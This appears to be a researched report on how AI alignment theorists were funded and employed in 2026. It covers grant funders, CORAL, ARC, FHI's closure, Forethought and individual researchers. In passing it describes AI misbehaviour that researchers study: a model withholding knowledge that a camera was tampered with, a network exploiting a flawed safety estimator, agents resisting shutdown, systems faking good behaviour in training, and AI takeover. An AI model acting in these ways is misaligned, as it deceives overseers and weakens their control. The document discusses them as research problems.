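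Payment can take months, even though the form is short. For its first round, Lightcone Commons planned to announce decisions two months after the deadline and pay within another month. A theorist who applied the day after the August 2026 deadline would have heard in January 2027 and had the money by February, nearly six months after applying. Habryka hopes to fix this with monthly rounds. Meanwhile, some people have budgets from which they can make direct grants on their own authority. If one of them gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to the project refills that person's budget. The aim is for most successful applicants to get at least part of their money within a week or two.

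When the grant runs out, the researcher has to apply again, perhaps to different evaluators, whereas an employee's salary continues by default. The grantee may also be turned down after months of waiting. To avoid being funded twice, Demski promised not to accept two grants for the same period and to return part of the money if he took a job.

Even an announced grant can be withdrawn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund published a recommendation for John Wentworth on 30 September 2026 and withdrew it on 3 October, citing public statements by him that it found objectionable. He kept a speculation grant that the fund had already paid. Employers also dismiss people over public statements, but employees often have a notice period or some right of appeal.

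### Where a theorist can apply in late 2026

For years the Long-Term Future Fund was the obvious place to apply for a grant. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers a period in which the fund paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million, accepted 37% of applications and took a median of 29 days to respond. In 2025, the year after Demski's long wait, it made only 20 grants, worth $1.2 million.

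The LTFF's managers closed it in August 2026. *Closing the LTFF* (2026) gives several reasons, including that they had other work they thought more valuable. Another was that the fund belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity for which grants to individuals, companies and policy work could be legally complicated. The announcement's author had begun to avoid considering some applications because of what the charity could handle, although these unusual grants were often the most exciting. Most of the fund's grants caused no such difficulty, but independent theorists need grants to individuals, which could.

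The charity replaced the fund with the Transformative AI Fund, which has full-time staff and started with about $1 million. That would fund seven people for a year on Demski's budget, if it paid for nothing else. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) promises quick replies but sets no target for them. The waiting times and amounts below are as of 1 November and come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide for applicants.

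| Funder | Size of grants | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, main round | About $549,000 on average in 2026, mostly to organisations | Five months from deadline to announcement in 2026 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Typically $10,000 to $150,000 | Six to eight weeks, currently longer |
| GTR AI Safety Fund, Berlin | Not published | First reply within 21 days, as a target |
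| Manifund | Up to $500,000; about $42,000 per project in 2026 | Sometimes days, if a donor is interested |
| BlueDot Impact, career transition grants | Generally $20,000 to $200,000 | 12 days on average |
| BlueDot Impact, rapid grants | Up to $20,000 | Five days on average |

BlueDot's larger grants are meant for people switching to AI safety or biosecurity, not for people like Demski who have worked in the field for years. The GTR fund accepts applicants at any career stage and asks for only one to three pages and a CV. It opened in September 2026, after the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years, and it is too early to tell whether it will favor theoretical work.

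Small grants are now easy to find but hard to live on. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants made by people Manifund has given budgets to, worth $5.1 million in total, or about $15,000 each. In summer 2026 grantmaking.ai received 581 applications and divided $1 million among 33 projects, about $30,000 each. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which Max Harms manages, gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. Each grant was $16,500, about six weeks of what Demski said he needed. Such sums can pay for a summer's work or cover a gap between larger grants, but they don't suit research that takes three years to produce its first substantial paper.

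### How much money there is

The shortage of long grants isn't due to a general shortage of money. Manifund's figures for each funder add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The 2026 total is probably too high, because some money is counted twice when one funder gives through another, several of the amounts are plans, and the largest also covers other catastrophic risks. Still, the public totals for individual funders suggest that the growth is real. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, recommended $34 million in its 2025 round and $63 million in its main 2026 round.

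More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which plans to spend $1 billion on catastrophic risks. Its staff usually find projects themselves rather than wait for applications. The OpenAI Foundation is expected to contribute about $250 million but has no application route for AI safety work. The six funders that Manifund lists as open to general applications account for about $142 million, or 8% of the total.

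Even those six are less independent than they look. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds much of Coefficient Giving's spending, also paid for almost half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, and Tallinn paid for the rest. Both men are also giving through Lightcone Commons, which expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round. A theorist who applies to all three may be asking the same two people for money, though different evaluators will read the applications.

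Large funders have a practical reason to prefer organisations. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. That looks low by November, when Manifund counted 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI grant teams alone. But even if there were 100, each would have about $18 million a year to place, and making one grant of that size to an institute is far less work than finding and checking about 130 researchers like Demski at $144,000 each.

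Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026), which invites founders to start AI safety organisations, fits this pattern. Its smallest awards run from $200,000 to $2 million. The lower end isn't far above Demski's budget, but a theorist has to found an organisation to get it, and may then spend much of the week on hiring and accounts. The advantage for the funder is that an organisation can employ people who would never apply for a grant, and can keep them on when one donor leaves. The offer is less attractive to the many theorists who want to work alone on a hard problem.

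More money will probably come from people who own shares in AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. His projection depended on Anthropic and OpenAI both completing their planned IPOs. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate of $37 billion to $100 billion a year. Ransohoff expects much of the early money to be spent on making the arrival of advanced AI go well.

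These are forecasts of all giving, and most of it may go to hospitals, universities or other causes the new donors care about. If 5% of Berger's $40 billion went to AI safety, that would be $2 billion a year, enough to double the 2026 total. The timing is also uncertain, because employees often have to wait months after a listing before they can sell shares, and many will take longer to decide what to support. Donors new to the field will probably rely on existing advisers and funds, at least at first, so theorists will still need to convince some of the same people.

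### Theory's share

Manifund also runs *Trace* (2026), the largest database of AI safety grants. At its launch in August 2026, according to *Announcing Trace* (2026), it covered $2.8 billion from more than 700 funders, and by November it had reached $3.5 billion and 4,900 grants. It draws on funders' websites, tax filings and recipients' own disclosures. AI assigns most of the cause-area labels, and Manifund warns that they may be wrong. Where a funder publishes no figures, the database contains a rough estimate. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, it itemises only 9% of an estimated $47 million.

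Those labels are too unreliable for a direct count of theory grants, but the total is useful for scale. MIRI took in less than $65 million between 2013 and 2024, which is under 2% of the money in Trace, and much of it went to engineers, outreach and administration rather than theory. Including other theory groups would raise the percentage, though most of them have been much smaller than MIRI.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list allows a closer estimate because it names each recipient. Seven of the grants, listed in the earlier table, are for recipients whose main work is agent foundations or closely related theory. They total $1.67 million, or 4.9% of the $34.33 million the fund recommended. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an analysis based on a brief look at each recipient's website, classified 86% of the money as going to AI, so theory would be just under 6% of the AI portion.

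A looser definition would also count grants to Timaeus, the Topos Institute, Live Theory and PIBBSS (now called Principles of Intelligence), which all support some theoretical or conceptual work. This doubles the figure to $3.3 million, or nearly 10%. That is an overestimate, because it counts all of their work as theory and because $994,000 of the $1,014,000 for PIBBSS depended on PIBBSS raising matching donations. Both percentages leave out theorists at larger organisations.

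Other funders probably give theory a smaller share. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's method favours projects with one keen supporter, and Tallinn has long backed unusual work. Open Philanthropy spent about two-thirds of its 2024 technical safety money on evaluations and benchmarks, according to Longterm Wiki's *Brief Analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, though in 2025 it invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety, including theory. Individual grantmakers also differ. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* calls for technical work ambitious enough to apply to systems far more capable than people, which agent foundations aims to provide.

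Salaries offer a rough check. If there were three dozen full-time theorists in 2025 and each cost as much as Garrabrant had at MIRI, the total would be about $7.5 million, or 1.3% of that year's $566 million. Universities or governments pay some of them, which lowers the amount that grants must cover, but offices and support staff raise it. The share for 2025 seems likely to be between 1% and 3%, and more likely in the lower half of that range.

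A few large grants could make the 2026 figure quite different. Timaeus, which began with a grant of $143,000, now has a share in a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *Regranting in 2026*. Coefficient Giving has also committed $10 million, more than the estimated annual cost of all three dozen theorists, to an institute that the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman is setting up.

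## CORAL and the Alignment Research Center, two small theory groups

Some theorists set up an organisation instead of working alone on grants. The Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) are nonprofits that each pursue a single mathematical agenda. CORAL consists of Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, who developed infra-Bayesianism. It tried to raise money on Manifund for a third researcher but received none. ARC, in Berkeley, has advertised salaries of up to $400,000 but has only five full-time researchers.

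### The learning-theoretic agenda

Learning theorists can prove that certain algorithms perform well given enough data, but the proofs usually assume a simpler world than an AI agent would face. Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda tries to extend such results to agents with limited computing power in a world more complicated than themselves. If it succeeded, a researcher could state some assumptions about an AI system and prove that a particular method of aligning it works. Kosoy's *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* lists three areas of current work, including compositional learning theory and metacognitive agents. Compositional learning theory studies how algorithms benefit when the world consists of separate parts. For example, a machine with ten dials, each with ten settings, has ten billion configurations, but if each dial has a separate effect, a learner needs only about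 100 facts to predict them all. Kosoy hopes such a theory will explain why neural networks generalise as they do, or lead to rival algorithms with stronger guarantees. The work on metacognitive agents, which reason about their own reasoning, includes the problem of traps, which are mistakes that an agent can never undo and so can't safely learn about by trial and error.

The remaining area concerns several agents learning about each other. Classical results assume that one of the learner's hypotheses is true. But a learner is usually more complex than any hypothesis it can consider, so two similar learners may be unable to represent each other. Infra-Bayesianism allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world, and the agent plans for the worst case for the rest.

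### An appeal for a third researcher

In a Manifund appeal, Kosoy asked for enough to cover one new person's salary, employment costs, overheads and conference travel for about a year. The appeal probably dates from 2025 or 2026, because Kosoy lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the past year's donors, and the fund's recommendations include CORAL in 2025 but not in 2024. CORAL had spent about $400,000 in the previous year, or about $200,000 for each of its two researchers. A third researcher on similar terms would have cost about as much as Scott Garrabrant did at MIRI.

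Manifund asks applicants about the project's goals, the use of the money, the team's track record, the most likely causes of failure, and how much they have raised in the past 12 months and from whom. Kosoy's answers were short. Kosoy wrote that the two of them had "produced much relevant research over the years", alone and with collaborators. Kosoy also wrote that the project could fail if they found nobody suitable, if the person they hired was not skilled enough, or if the chosen research direction did not work.

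The appeal closed with no money raised and no comments. That is weak evidence about what donors think of the agenda, since a donor who had read it and disagreed might have left a question or an objection. Perhaps hardly any potential donors looked at it. The amount was also a problem if it was anywhere near $200,000, which is nearly five times what the average project on Manifund received in 2026. Abram Demski, whose appeal on the same site succeeded, had a donor lined up before he published it.

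CORAL's existing money came from five sources. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that pays for ambitious research, funded the group. So did a donor lottery, in which people pool their donations and one of them, drawn at random, decides where the whole pool goes. The Long-Term Future Fund and MIRI paid Kosoy personally.

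Several of these funding sources can't be relied on again. The Long-Term Future Fund has closed. A lottery has a new winner each time, who may have other interests. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), a guide for donors by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes CORAL as formerly funded by MIRI and needing to support itself after MIRI changed direction. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $140,000 for CORAL in 2025, including a $50,000 advance. The full amount would cover about a third of a year's spending.

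Half of the $140,000 came from the fund's Freedom group of evaluators, which included Mowshowitz. He rated his confidence in CORAL as high and thought its work "worth continuing even if the progress isn't what one might hope", but admitted that he hadn't made time to get into the theory. Without having studied the mathematics, he can't tell a donor much about whether CORAL is close to a result, though it may well deserve the money.

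### Joining CORAL

CORAL's route for newcomers is the summer fellowship run by Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), where Kosoy offered to mentor people in 2026. The typical applicant would be a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher in mathematics or computer science. Kosoy did not require those credentials, but did require research experience that included proving non-trivial original theorems. A strong candidate would also have a publication, a preprint or something comparable.

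Fellows choose a project from Kosoy's list and work on it alone or in a group. They usually take an existing idea from the agenda and write a more detailed or rigorous account of it, perhaps proving some basic results that later work will need. This helps CORAL because a theory that only two people know well is hard for anyone else to extend or check. The fellowship also lets Kosoy see how a possible colleague works, much as workshops did for MIRI.

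Exceptional fellows might then get a further paid research fellowship at CORAL, also for a fixed period, if funding is available. Kosoy believes that the agenda has many problems ready for people to work on in parallel and that it mainly lacks researchers. CORAL's finances suggest that it is also short of money to pay them, so even a mathematician who does excellent work over the summer might not get a further fellowship.

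### Predicting a network without running it

Paul Christiano founded ARC in 2021 after leading OpenAI's language model alignment team. The first well-known problem ARC worked on was eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report information it has but doesn't show in its ordinary outputs. For example, a model might be predicting what a security camera will record. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may correctly predict a picture of an undisturbed room while representing internally that the valuables are gone. ARC wanted a training method that would make the model report the theft.

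ARC now works on the more general problem of predicting a neural network's behaviour by analysing its structure. The usual alternative is sampling, which means running the network on many inputs and counting the failures. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a physicist's account of two weeks there, explains why sampling is inadequate for rare disasters. A system that fails once in a million uses would fail a thousand times a day if people used it a billion times a day. If the acceptable rate is 10⁻³⁰, nobody can test for it directly, because it takes about 3 × 10³⁰ runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is that low. At a billion runs a second, this would take around 95 trillion years.

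Analysis could in principle do better. Suppose a researcher shows that a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability below 10⁻¹⁰. Multiplying the probabilities gives an upper bound of 10⁻³⁰. Most of the difficulty is in establishing independence. If a single cause, such as a skilled attacker, could bring about all three conditions together, the true probability could be as high as 10⁻¹⁰, which is 10²⁰ times that bound.

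A small calculation shows how analysis can beat sampling on more ordinary questions too. Suppose an artificial neuron adds up 100 independent inputs, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The total has a standard deviation of 10 and roughly follows a bell curve, so the average output is about 10/√(2π), or 3.989. The exact answer is 3.979. Getting that close by running the neuron on random inputs would typically take about 340,000 runs. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that an analytical estimate can always be at least as good as sampling with the same amount of computing. This neuron is easy to analyze because its inputs are independent and it is untrained. Training creates dependencies throughout a network, and an estimator has to account for them.

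*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how ARC hopes to do this. ARC would monitor a network during training, detect structure as it forms, and turn that structure into advice for an estimator. It would then use the estimator, with a description of the inputs the network will meet, to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure. Finally, it would train the network to lower that probability. Unlike sampling, this could work even if no catastrophe had been observed. The last step needs a very good estimator, though, because training against a flawed one could produce a network that exploits the flaws.

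### Progress and odds

According to Winer, the matching sampling principle has changed the agenda considerably since early 2025 by producing many concrete technical problems, and work on those has clarified the larger plan. The visiting physicist also found the daily work surprisingly concrete, with much of it spent arguing about combinatorics at a whiteboard. The results so far concern small artificial cases. *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, a page from the mentored research programme MATS, describes Winer's subject as how such estimates can beat sampling "in toy setups". The projects it offers newcomers include estimating the average output of simple networks and finding counterexamples to proposed algorithms.

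Nobody can yet do this for a large language model. Christiano's example was giving GPT-5.6 randomly generated mathematics problems. He could run the model to measure how often it was right, but he could not derive that rate from how the model works.

He describes the agenda as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. Mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found one eventually. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, so if gradient descent, the standard training procedure, can produce a behaviour, a similar search can explain it. He thinks this is less likely than not.

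Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. Including smaller benefits, he estimates that its work over the next few years would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. MIRI's leaders also thought that several research directions had small chances of success, and they stopped funding their own, but Christiano thinks a one-in-ten chance justifies giving up most of his other work. He also says that if the technical bet is wrong, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, a prospect that donors to agent foundations have rarely been offered.

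The case for ARC depends on existing alignment methods failing, and Christiano puts the chance that they break down before broadly superhuman AI at 20–30%. He accepts that there is a serious argument against working there, because in the other 70–80% of cases the methods could work in principle, but developers may apply them so badly that AI still takes over. Someone who considers this the most likely disaster would do better to improve how companies use existing methods.

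### ARC's staff, pay and hiring

In early 2022 ARC had two researchers, Christiano and Mark Xu, and its post *ARC is hiring!* announced that it wanted one or two more. By the end of that year it had eight employees, according to Intellispect, a database of charities' tax filings. But the eight included people outside the theory team, because ARC also housed a project that tested models for dangerous abilities. That project later became a separate organisation, METR, according to METR's page *Paul Christiano*.

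Christiano left in 2024 to head AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. His job there, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, was to design and conduct tests of frontier models. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher with a doctorate in set theory, ran ARC in his absence. In his 2025 count of the field, Stephen McAleese put ARC's staff at four. Christiano returned as executive director in the second half of 2026, with Hilton as vice president of research, and expected the group to grow quickly.

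The Alignment Research Center's team page lists five full-time researchers, including both of them, and one person in operations. The other three researchers are Victor Lecomte, a theoretical computer scientist; Wilson Wu, who had worked on other ways to interpret networks; and Mike Winer, a statistical physicist. ARC has therefore added three research posts in nearly five years. It has hired more people than that, but Xu, Eric Neyman and George Robinson are no longer on the list. An earlier MATS page lists Neyman and Robinson as researchers.

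For the 2022 round, ARC advertised salaries of $150,000 to $400,000, depending on experience. The top of that range is nearly twice the cost of Garrabrant's salary and benefits at MIRI in 2023. It is also far above the rates that the learning theory group Timaeus offered contractors in early 2026, which were based on salaries of $80,000 to $160,000 plus a premium of about 30%.

In 2022, applicants to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) filled in a short form, had several interviews of one to two hours each, and then did a paid day of sample work. ARC preferred a longer trial if the applicant could manage one. *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* describes the 2023 process, which had a three-hour take-home test, a 30-minute call and a day on site. ARC paused hiring in January 2024 and expected to reopen it in the second half of the year.

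Most people now start at ARC as visiting researchers, typically for ten weeks, and move to a permanent job if both sides want it. The standard for permanent jobs is higher. People can also come through MATS, where an ARC mentor meets each fellow for at least an hour a week. Applicants need to know mathematics, physics or computer science at the level of a strong undergraduate at a top-20 university, and be potentially interested in joining ARC full-time by September 2027. Unlike Kosoy, ARC doesn't ask them to have proved original theorems, but it prefers people who can make progress without a formal problem statement.

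Informal contact matters as well. The visiting physicist met Winer at a workshop on AI and physics, took him to dinner when Winer gave a talk at Yale, and got an invitation to Berkeley. ARC gave the physicist small research problems suited to a background in statistical physics. An outsider could begin useful work there within two weeks, which seems unlikely at CORAL given its reading list.

### Why the two groups fared differently

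In 2022, early in its history, ARC received $4.5 million and spent $1.4 million, leaving $3.1 million, enough for more than two years at that rate. Its accounts for that year also covered the project that became METR, so the surplus can't all count as donors' support for theory. CORAL needed five funders to cover one year at $400,000. A group with money in the bank can advertise posts before it has found people to fill them and can promise a successful trainee a job, but CORAL can't do either.

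A special relationship with one funder doesn't explain the gap very well, because Jaan Tallinn has funded both groups. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center* summarises $2.52 million in tracked grants to ARC, mostly from 2022: $2.18 million from Tallinn, about $265,000 from Open Philanthropy and $72,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. Tallinn was also the donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant to CORAL. ARC and CORAL received similar amounts in that fund's two most recent lists before 2026, according to the 2025 announcement and the *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

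| Recipient | Recommended in 2024 | Recommended in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | $197,000 | Not listed |
| CORAL | Not listed | $140,000 |
| Eisenstat's programme | $103,000 | $593,000 |
| Timaeus | $343,000 | $276,000 |
| Topos Institute | $213,000 | $220,000 |

A group may be missing from the table because it was turned down or because it didn't apply, so its absence means little. The table does show that Tallinn's large early support for ARC did not continue through this fund at anything near the same level. The tracked grants don't show who paid for most of the theory team's work while Christiano was away. Losing MIRI's support doesn't clearly set CORAL apart from ARC, which also had a major patron to lose in Tallinn.

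ARC's closer connection to current neural networks probably helped, at least with recruitment. A statistical physicist can recognise one of its problems as physics, and a donor can see what success would look like. Timaeus, which also works on real networks, was hiring three research scientists and an engineer in April 2026. Still, Sam Eisenstat's agent foundations programme received more money in 2025 than ARC and CORAL received in both years together. And donors gave ARC most of its tracked money in 2022, before its agenda became so concrete, when it was working on latent knowledge, a problem that the visiting physicist had found hard to turn into experiments on existing models.

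ARC's location has obvious advantages. It rents space in Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley with 15 to 20 safety organisations and free meals, where researchers from different groups share tables. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, also based there, is on ARC's board. Kosoy's contact address is at an Israeli charity, the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience. There is little evidence that distance from Berkeley determined how either group fared, though it may mean fewer chance meetings with donors and recruits. Robinson lived in London while working for ARC, Timaeus employs people remotely with hubs on three continents, and CORAL won money from a British agency. Two groups are too few to separate the effect of location from their other differences.

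Christiano's reputation is the most obvious explanation. He had led an alignment team at a frontier lab and helped invent the standard method of training language models from human feedback, so donors in 2022 had reasons to back him that didn't depend on judging ARC's mathematics. Kosoy is well regarded among alignment theorists and sits on the senior editorial board of the Alignment Journal, which Christiano advises, but that standing is less visible to donors who don't follow the theory.

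ARC stayed open for more than two years without Christiano, so it didn't need his reputation to survive, although the team stayed at around four people. Since his return it has advertised for a chief of staff and someone to lead the automation of its research, and it plans another hiring round for researchers. His reputation may explain this hiring, but in 2026 the field also received far more money and AI systems became much better at mathematics. In September, Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported his appointment to OpenAI's board, which came too late to explain ARC's earlier funding.

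## Conceptual researchers after the Future of Humanity Institute

CORAL and ARC mainly want people who can do mathematics. Until a hiring freeze in 2020, researchers who used arguments rather than mathematics could apply to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group in Oxford University's Faculty of Philosophy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, initially for three years, to study large questions about humanity's future. He brought in researchers from philosophy, mathematics, economics and computer science, and tried to protect them from the usual academic pressures.

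### What the institute offered

This protection was limited in the early years. Sandberg (2024) recalled in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that FHI then employed only three researchers besides Bostrom. They sometimes took on less relevant work to pay the bills, and felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognise as scholarship.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* shows what more freedom allowed. In 2009 he began a book about risks to humanity's survival. The chapter on AI kept growing, and in 2014 it came out as its own book. Few employers would have let a researcher spend five years on what was supposed to be one chapter. In 2011 and 2012, FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on technical AI safety, before MIRI hired its first full-time theorists.

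The book's success brought in more money. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Shortly before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff, but far fewer worked on alignment, because the total includes administrators, a biosecurity team and an AI governance team that became the institute's largest group.

FHI hired people for two or three years at a time because the university made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone. These short contracts let FHI take chances on unusual candidates, but it offered extensions to perhaps 30% of them, and the rest had to look for another job when their first contract ended.

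### Two closures at Oxford

FHI had plenty of money when its decline began. It never spent a large part of the £13.3 million, which Sandberg attributes to the faculty's limited capacity to process new appointments and to the hiring freezes that followed. Even routine payments were slow. After a funder and the university had both approved one small grant, FHI staff had to read and write 308 emails before they could use the money.

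In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from raising money or hiring. The freeze was especially damaging because FHI's contracts were short, so people kept leaving and FHI could not replace them. The AI governance team left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became an independent organisation. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Two months later MIRI parted with its agent foundations team because its leaders had lost faith in the research, whereas FHI's leaders still believed in their research but did not control hiring.

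Sandberg's history is an insider's account and does not give the faculty's reasons for the freeze. He accepts that FHI was partly to blame, because it put too little effort into university politics and several times misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages. Without the faculty's reasons, it is hard to tell whether a more diplomatic institute would have survived.

The Global Priorities Institute, also at Oxford, opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. The institute gave no reason in its closing statement. Its philosophers, economists and psychologists studied how to do the most good, and a few of them worked on alignment. Elliott Thornley, for example, wrote about how to design AI agents that don't resist being switched off, a problem close to corrigibility.

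### Forethought's research posts

Forethought is a nonprofit that studies how to manage the arrival of superintelligent AI. Its *Donate* page lists defunct organisations that inspired it, including both Oxford institutes and Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations team, which examined the beliefs behind the foundation's giving, particularly about AI. Tom Davidson, a senior researcher at Forethought, came from that team in early 2025. Forethought's Oxford office is in Trajan House, where FHI spent its last years.

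Only part of Forethought's work is alignment research. It studies what character an AI system should have and whether people could make deals with misaligned systems. But it also studies how a small group might use AI to seize power and who should govern resources in space, and it tends to think that problems other than misalignment are especially neglected. Someone who wants to work only on corrigibility might therefore find it a worse fit than FHI was.

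In October 2025 Forethought advertised for researchers at two levels in *(Senior) Research Fellow*. Senior fellows needed a strong record of original research, particularly on poorly understood questions that cross disciplines, and their own ideas about what to work on next. Research fellows could still be forming their views, but Forethought wanted them to have become obsessed with a project and done it well, most likely in research but possibly in another field. Neither level required a degree. Forethought was also open to hosting visiting researchers for 3 to 12 months.

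At Forethought, senior fellows would choose their own research directions. Research fellows would begin by working with senior colleagues and spend 20–50% of their time on their own ideas. Everyone would meet the director, Max Dalton, each week. One researcher had an agreement with Dalton to work on whatever seemed important unless Dalton objected, which he had not done by late 2025. But the research has to help with the transition to advanced AI, and staff regularly discuss whether they are working on the right things. In a comment on *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought maybe*, a staff member warned that Forethought might not be ideal for people who work best out of pure curiosity.

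The UK salaries were £130,000 to £150,000 for senior fellows and £80,000 to £105,000 for research fellows, with slightly higher pay in Berkeley. At Forethought's exchange rate, the top of the research fellow range is about $142,000, close to the $144,000 that Abram Demski requested. Forethought's *Careers* also lists benefits on top of the salary, including private health insurance, 33 days of leave including public holidays, and a pension contribution of up to £10,000 a year.

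The research advertisement did not describe the selection process. Forethought's *Operations Associate / Manager* describes the process planned for an operations job in 2026: a short form, a paid take-home test, an interview, reference checks and a paid trial of one to three days. The research round may have been similar, but it is easier to design a test for an operations candidate than for a researcher who will choose their own questions.

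Forethought had nine staff at the time, six of them researchers. It said in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) that it expected to hire at least three more. By late November 2026, its *About us* page listed 14 staff, nine of them researchers. That is a net gain of three researchers, but the round may have produced more hires if some of the original six have left, or fewer if some of the newcomers arrived by other routes. None of the newcomers listed is a senior research fellow. The only two people with that title, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill, were there before the round.

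A lack of money may have limited the hiring. Forethought's basic 2026 budget was $4.1 million for about 13 full-time staff, and its larger budget was $5.1 million for about 16. Each additional person would cost more than $320,000, including overheads and programme expenses. While the round was still open, Dalton wrote in *Forethought has room for more funding* that he might want to make more offers than he could pay for. FHI, by contrast, had money it could not use to hire people.

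### Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

The Worldview Investigations team lost several of its main researchers in 2025. Davidson went to Forethought, Lukas Finnveden to Redwood Research, and Joe Carlsmith, who had led the team, to Anthropic in November. Carlsmith, who has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford, had written long reports on whether AI systems would seek power and whether they might fake good behaviour during training. Open Philanthropy had given him almost seven years to work out what he thought about AI, which he called a better version of the philosophical career he had once hoped for.

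In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gave two main reasons for the move. Anthropic wanted help with the document that describes how its model Claude should behave, and he thought he was unusually well suited to this task, which was both philosophical and technical. He also wanted to see how his plans for solving alignment would work in practice and to get to know the people most likely to carry them out, having previously written about AI companies from a distance.

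One of Carlsmith's doubts was whether the job itself would do much good. If most of the danger comes from AI systems that ignore their instructions, better instructions will not help much. Anyone can write a rule telling a system not to take over the world, but it is much harder to build a system that obeys it. Carlsmith had some sympathy for this argument but thought the work worth trying.

He also thought Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he was unsure. A leading company can publish safety research on the most capable models, show the public examples of dangerous behaviour and support regulation. But Anthropic also adds to the race between companies, and he was wary of counting on it to act well when that would cost it a lot of money. He put the chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future at 10% or more. He thought that neither Anthropic nor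 anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a more prudent world would not let any company try.

Before accepting, he negotiated what he could publish. He needs Anthropic's approval to write about his work there, but he can write freely on other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he is speaking for himself. He also expected informal pressure, and said that no longer being able to do the public writing he wanted would be a strong reason to leave.

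Readers were more worried about his shares. One asked why someone who would help judge Claude's character should lose money if he concluded that Anthropic ought to stop. Carlsmith agreed that this was a conflict of interest. He planned to accept the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own and his family's security, and to reconsider later. Another reader said that Anthropic was offering mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000 a year, though Carlsmith's job might be on a different scale. That is more than two and a half times the top of Forethought's advertised range for senior fellows, so a nonprofit would struggle to compete on pay.

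A year later, Carlsmith seems to have the arrangement he wanted. *Joe Carlsmith*, published by Forethought, describes him as working on Claude's constitution and writing independently about philosophy and the future. But few conceptual researchers could expect the same terms, because Carlsmith was already well known and could have gone back to other work.

### Steven Byrnes at the Astera Institute

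Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, took up AI safety as a hobby around 2018 or 2019. He wanted to know how to make an AI system safe if it learned roughly as a human brain does, so he taught himself neuroscience. A grant let him work on the question full-time in 2021, and the Astera Institute, a private foundation in California, hired him about a year later. He said in *EAI Alignment Speaker Series 1* that he worked for Astera remotely from the Boston area.

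In September 2026, his forum profile, *Steven Byrnes*, still listed him as a Research Fellow at Astera. It showed 19 posts from January through August. Most were about the risks of different ways of building AI, and the longest, a 42-minute read, was about giving AI systems something like human social drives. Another, which he may have written in his own time, was about ultraviolet light and cancer.

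Byrnes's post has lasted longer than most contracts at FHI, and it seems to suit a slow and unusual project very well. Others would find it hard to plan on getting such a job, because it depends on a foundation becoming interested in one person's ideas. Byrnes got his after a period on a grant, and a newcomer would probably need similar support first.

### Judging people without theorems

Vanessa Kosoy asks applicants to CORAL's summer fellowship to have proved original theorems. A competent stranger can check a theorem without sharing its author's views about AI, but it is harder to tell from a theorem whether its author can choose problems that matter.

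For conceptual researchers, the nearest equivalent is a body of public writing. Forethought asked people recommending candidates to think of their favourite bloggers and commenters on LessWrong. This forum publishes a lot of alignment research and grew out of a blog that FHI helped to start. Forethought offered £10,000 for a recommendation that led to a senior hire, if it had not already planned to contact the person. One of its research fellows, Linch Zhang, writes a newsletter and was a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund. Another, Mia Taylor, previously spent three years at the Center on Long-Term Risk and has a bachelor's degree in mathematics and computer science. FHI would have struggled to hire either of them, because the university made it almost impossible to hire people who had not followed a conventional academic path.

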